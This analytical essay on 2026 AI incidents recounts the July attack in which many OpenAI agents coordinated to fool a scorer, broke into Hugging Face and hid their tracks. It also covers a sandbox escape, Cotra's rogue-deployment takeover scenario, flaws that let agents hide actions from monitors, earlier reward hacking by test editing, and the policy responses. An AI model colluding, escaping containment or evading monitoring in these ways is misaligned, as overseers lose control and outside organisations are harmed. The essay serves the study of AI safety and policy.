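The attack is much weaker evidence about whether different companies' models would cooperate. Sol took part too, but OpenAI had trained both models. The agents also had an unusually good reason to help each other, because a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators mostly studied those that had used the message board, so the high rate of participation doesn't apply to agents that never found it.

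### Whether this was the last major warning

Ajeya Cotra, an investigator at METR, suggested in August 2026 that the attack might be the last major warning shot. She compared it with the reward hacking that people knew about six months earlier, when single agents typically changed the tests their code had to pass or opened files containing the answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them, and tried to cover their tracks. Cotra felt that this was more than halfway from the earlier incidents to a full AI takeover.

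She thinks another advance of this size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She expects the best agents to be able to do this within about six months. They could then disable the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually take control of it, and they might then do the same to governments that depended on the same models.

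Cotra thinks it is a serious possibility, though not certain, that people won't get another warning as clear as this one. She gives two main reasons. Future agents could hide their activities better, which she thinks the July agents could easily have done if they had been trying to fool people. Companies could also cover up their problems. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much about the attack.

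Her estimate of the distance to a takeover is the least convincing part of her argument, because she assumes that scale, teamwork, ambition and deception advance together, and she extrapolates from two points. The July agents had no apparent goal beyond their tests, so a lasting rogue deployment would require a change in agents' goals as well as their capabilities. Astra's results also show that a model can be better at hiding than its predecessor and also more likely to respect many of its limits.

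The best objection to the idea of a last warning is that concealment has to work nearly every time, because a single careless agent can expose a whole group. More incidents seem likely, since Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent them. If each of ten more incidents has a 90% chance of staying hidden, there is a 65% chance that people discover at least one. AISI's tests give another reason to expect discovery, since Astra attacked outsiders in plain view even though it is better at hiding.

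This objection is weaker if the incidents have a common cause. If all ten involve copies of one model, and the copies are either all careful or all careless, the chance of discovering any incident could be as low as 10%. The incidents people discover may also be the less serious ones, because the most capable agents would be best at hiding. Cotra's claim is therefore more plausible for warnings as severe and as easy to interpret as the July attack than for warnings in general.

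Her six months end in February 2027. If nothing comparable has come to light by then, it will be hard to tell whether agents are misbehaving less or their misbehaviour has become harder to detect.

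## What the 2026 incidents changed, and whether it came in time

The July attack is a good test of the expectation that smaller failures will make people act. People reacted quickly. OpenAI paused training twice, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development, and two members of Congress proposed a new law within days. But every safety measure the US government had adopted in response by early December 2026 was voluntary.

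Some earlier incidents had attracted much less attention. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026. JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that came to light on 1 July, may be the first that AI has run from start to finish, but even most people working on AI policy missed it. The Hugging Face attack did no major damage but had a much larger effect, perhaps because no criminal had told the agents to carry it out.

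### What developers did

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a July interview that the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training after it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that he didn't say whether the pause covered every model or only the one behind the attack. It also calls his surprise odd, because he had read the arguments that predicted this kind of failure. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists feeling an event viscerally as one of its conditions, and Altman's reaction supports this, since he had known the arguments for years without being affected in this way.

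OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was responding to both the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of cyber ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

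The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this publicly until 23 October.

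OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in late September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the sort of restraint Garfinkel had hoped for in 2020.

OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions, which is better evidence of real concern than a public statement would be. Astral Codex Ten argues that no company would invent an incident that forced it to stop training, although it allows that OpenAI might have needed to stop anyway and presented this as caution. However, the second pause lasted only eleven days, less than a tenth of the about four months that time horizons have recently taken to double.

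### What developers asked for

On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman had not signed when Astral Codex Ten covered the letter, but OpenAI's official account had endorsed it.

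The letter calls for the means to slow down but doesn't commit anyone to doing so. The journalist Shakeel Hashim explains why it could still matter. Each company believes that stopping alone would achieve little because its competitors would still build the same dangerous systems, and the United States has the same worry about China. Even if every company were willing to stop as long as the others did, they would first need to know this about each other, and Hashim thinks the letter's main purpose was to tell them. He expects an agreement with China to be much harder, since it would need a treaty that both countries wanted to sign and a way to check that neither was secretly breaking it.

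That brings the letter close to Yudkowsky's idea of a fire alarm. After July, an employee who wanted to slow down could point to the chief scientist's signature and had less reason to fear looking foolish. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic because of the letter, while Soares thought it was too little, too late.

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, arguing that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed. This is close to what Garfinkel predicted in 2023 about companies racing towards a disaster. According to Astral Codex Ten, a company that stopped alone would slow overall progress by less than 10%, because its staff and investors would move elsewhere. Even a 10% slowdown would only lengthen a four-month doubling time to about four and a half months.

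In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a call for joint defence against cyberattacks that use AI. 80,000 Hours notes that the call contains no binding commitments. It would do little to address the cause of the July attack, which came from inside one of the companies that signed.

### What the US government did

The government's approach was already voluntary before the attack. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June under which developers may give officials up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before sharing it with other partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

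After the attack, the White House worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret. In early August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising this strategy as "ad-hoc". On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing new models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

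The secrecy makes it hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the government was already running a "de facto involuntary" system for approving models. A company that depends on federal contracts may struggle to refuse an informal request. But Ball was describing the reaction to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, so this pressure isn't evidence that the July attack changed anything.

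On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November.

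The bill also has a large gap, since it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The July attack that prompted the bill began inside a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

Other politicians demanded information. The forecasting group Sentinel reported in August that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Thirty House Democrats sent the company 23 questions on 10 August, and their leader, Greg Casar, called its answers "insufficient" three weeks later. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September. He said OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it discovered that agents had compromised the test environment.

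Proposed laws became much more ambitious in September. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, but would override state AI laws.

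None of this became law before the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. A day earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut". Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

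On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

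The accord had no dates for several of its main steps until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the summer's incidents. The companies have promised to meet these dates, but the law does not require them to.

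### The practices of 16 October

The most specific government response was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and computer security. It sets out ten voluntary practices. Developers should stop agents from communicating outside intended channels and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security. After an incident, developers should check that their containment works before restarting agents. They should also notify the government and share information with the public.

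OpenAI could have prevented or shortened much of the July attack by following this advice. Its agents communicated through an internal service for weeks, and the company restarted its tests without fixing the underlying problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the advice as the government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments.

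The agencies also defined a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's limits. Such an action counts even if it happens during testing and harms no outsider. The definition therefore covers the July attack, which the Kill Switch Act might not. It would probably also cover the messages on the German wiki, since The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised communication with outsiders among the agencies' examples. The definition weakens one of OpenAI's excuses for its silence about the wiki, which was that the industry had no clear reporting standard.

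Companies can still decide not to report. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes the practices as a starting point and "not a new legal reporting duty". It proposes that countries agree on a short standard record of each incident or near miss, so that one laboratory's failure can serve as a warning to others. At present, companies may label similar events differently, for example as a safety anomaly or a cyber incident.

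### Has an alarm sounded?

An alarm has arguably sounded, in effect. The people building the most advanced AI have said publicly that they may need to slow down, and many politicians from both parties want new rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In another poll that month, half were concerned that AI would end the human race. A few years ago, people in many workplaces would have been embarrassed to express opinions like these.

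The election on 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, seemed to confirm that AI had become a major political issue. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two issues, some of these voters may have been thinking mainly about their utility bills. Many people oppose data centres because of their demand for electricity and water, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

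The main obstacle is President Trump. AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hold back the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. He can veto new laws, and Congress can override him only with two thirds of the votes in each house. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

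Two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to write bills and respond quickly to incidents. But in early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the main ideas for a law or on whether it should replace state rules.

The small amount of damage has also reassured some people. Astral Codex Ten criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured, and compares him to a cancer patient who takes comfort that the first symptom is only a cough. A mild first incident shows that a danger is real but gives little indication of how bad later incidents will be.

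People can easily change their standard for whether a warning shot worked after the event. The researcher Leo Gao set one in advance with a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* requires a single event, not a series of smaller ones, that directly causes several major AI developers to change direction sharply and put substantially more effort into alignment. At least two of the developers must come from a list that includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In December 2025, traders put the chance at 18%.

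The July attack probably falls short of this standard. OpenAI is the strongest candidate for a sharp change, but it had also been reacting to Astra's cyber ability, and a separate escape led to its second pause. The evidence for a second company on the list is much weaker. Google and Meta signed the accord, which covers controls and audits but not a new direction in research. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, but Anthropic isn't on Gao's list. Gao kept the right to settle ambiguous cases himself, and someone who gave more weight to the spirit of the question could decide differently.

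His standard is demanding and leaves out governments, and an event could fail it and still do a lot of good. But the result is evidence against the idea that one frightening incident will make the whole industry change course.

So the 2026 incidents may have served as an alarm that prompted people to call for a slowdown, but not to slow down. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic if he thought that nothing short of AGI would make alarm respectable. His view still fits what happened next. Many people agreed that somebody should act, but most of them waited for someone else to do it.

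### Was there enough time?

A response can be substantial and still come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that people could pass a point of no return without noticing, long before any catastrophe. A useful warning has to come before that point. A simple condition, which is not taken from any of these writers, shows how this depends on the speed of growth:

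*k* × *m* > *r*

Here *k* is the number of capability doublings left between the failure and the point of no return, *m* is the number of months each doubling takes, and *r* is the number of months from the failure to an effective response. With three doublings left, people have a year to respond if each doubling takes four months, but only three months if each takes one.

The table shows how many doublings would occur at different speeds between 11 July, when agents broke into Hugging Face, and each response. The last row assumes that the Kill Switch Act becomes law on 3 January, the last day of the present Congress, and that officials write the rules within the 90 days it allows.

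| Response | Months after the attack began | Doublings used at 7 months each | At 4 months each | At 1 month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement on slowing down, 18 August | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| White House accord, 29 September | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Federal voluntary practices, 16 October | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Minimum standards under the accord, 31 January | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
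| Kill-switch rules, early April | 8.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

At the recent speed of about four months per doubling, time horizons would grow to about four and a half times their length before even an unusually fast law took effect. At one month per doubling, they would double more than three times in the time needed for the voluntary practices alone. Activists expect a campaign for major legislation to take six years or more, which is long enough for at least 18 doublings at the recent speed. That would turn a time horizon of 16 hours into about 2,000 years of full-time work, so ordinary lawmaking is useful only if growth slows greatly or lawmakers started years ago.

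Nobody knows how many doublings are left. Cotra expected the best agents to be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. If she is right, the accord's minimum standards will arrive a month before then and the kill-switch rules a month after. A rogue deployment would make later responses much harder, though it isn't necessarily a point of no return.

Companies can respond much faster than governments, and the July attack seems to have made OpenAI faster. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, it began its pause the same day it spotted the escape. The September incident was smaller and involved OpenAI's own network, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is some evidence that one warning can shorten the response to the next.

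The response could also have started earlier. OpenAI's agents first misused the internal service on 20 April, 82 days before the attack. At four months per doubling, two thirds of a doubling passed before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem. Governments can also save time by preparing laws before an incident. Lieu and Moran introduced a bill in two days, and most of the time since then has gone on getting Congress to consider it.

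Gradual growth meets the condition only if it is also slow enough in calendar time. Growth in 2026 was roughly continuous and slow enough for companies to react, but it may be too fast for legislators.

### Treating the cause or the symptom

The condition assumes that the response works. Carlsmith doubts that warnings are enough, first because people can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. OpenAI seems to be in this position. After the September escape, it decided to train its most capable models "with no internet access". The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes its explanation, which cites the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In other words, OpenAI is trying to keep its models off the internet because it isn't confident that they would behave well there.

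Containment is sensible when nobody has a better solution, but it doesn't remove an agent's willingness to break rules when it is stuck. It also has to hold against agents that are getting better at finding flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a trial review of OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

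Carlsmith also worries that a fix may remove only the symptom, as when penalties teach a model to avoid being caught. Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't teach it to hide in this way. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor, so the company may have made some progress on the cause as well. AISI's less favourable results make it hard to say how much.

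Laws can also address the wrong problem. As *Preparing for a warning shot* observes, a failure lets people argue from something that has happened instead of something that might, but they may still learn the wrong lesson from it. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Such a review would help against criminals, but it would not have stopped an unreleased model from attacking another company during a test.

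A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would come closer to what is needed. Lau and colleagues report that it would expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

Reporting will matter more if containment works. People learned about the July attack because the company that agents broke into noticed and disclosed it. Outside researchers exposed the messages on the German wiki. If agents can no longer reach the internet, they will do less harm, but there will be no outside victim to report it. The next serious failure may happen entirely inside one company's systems, and the present rules would not require that company to disclose it.
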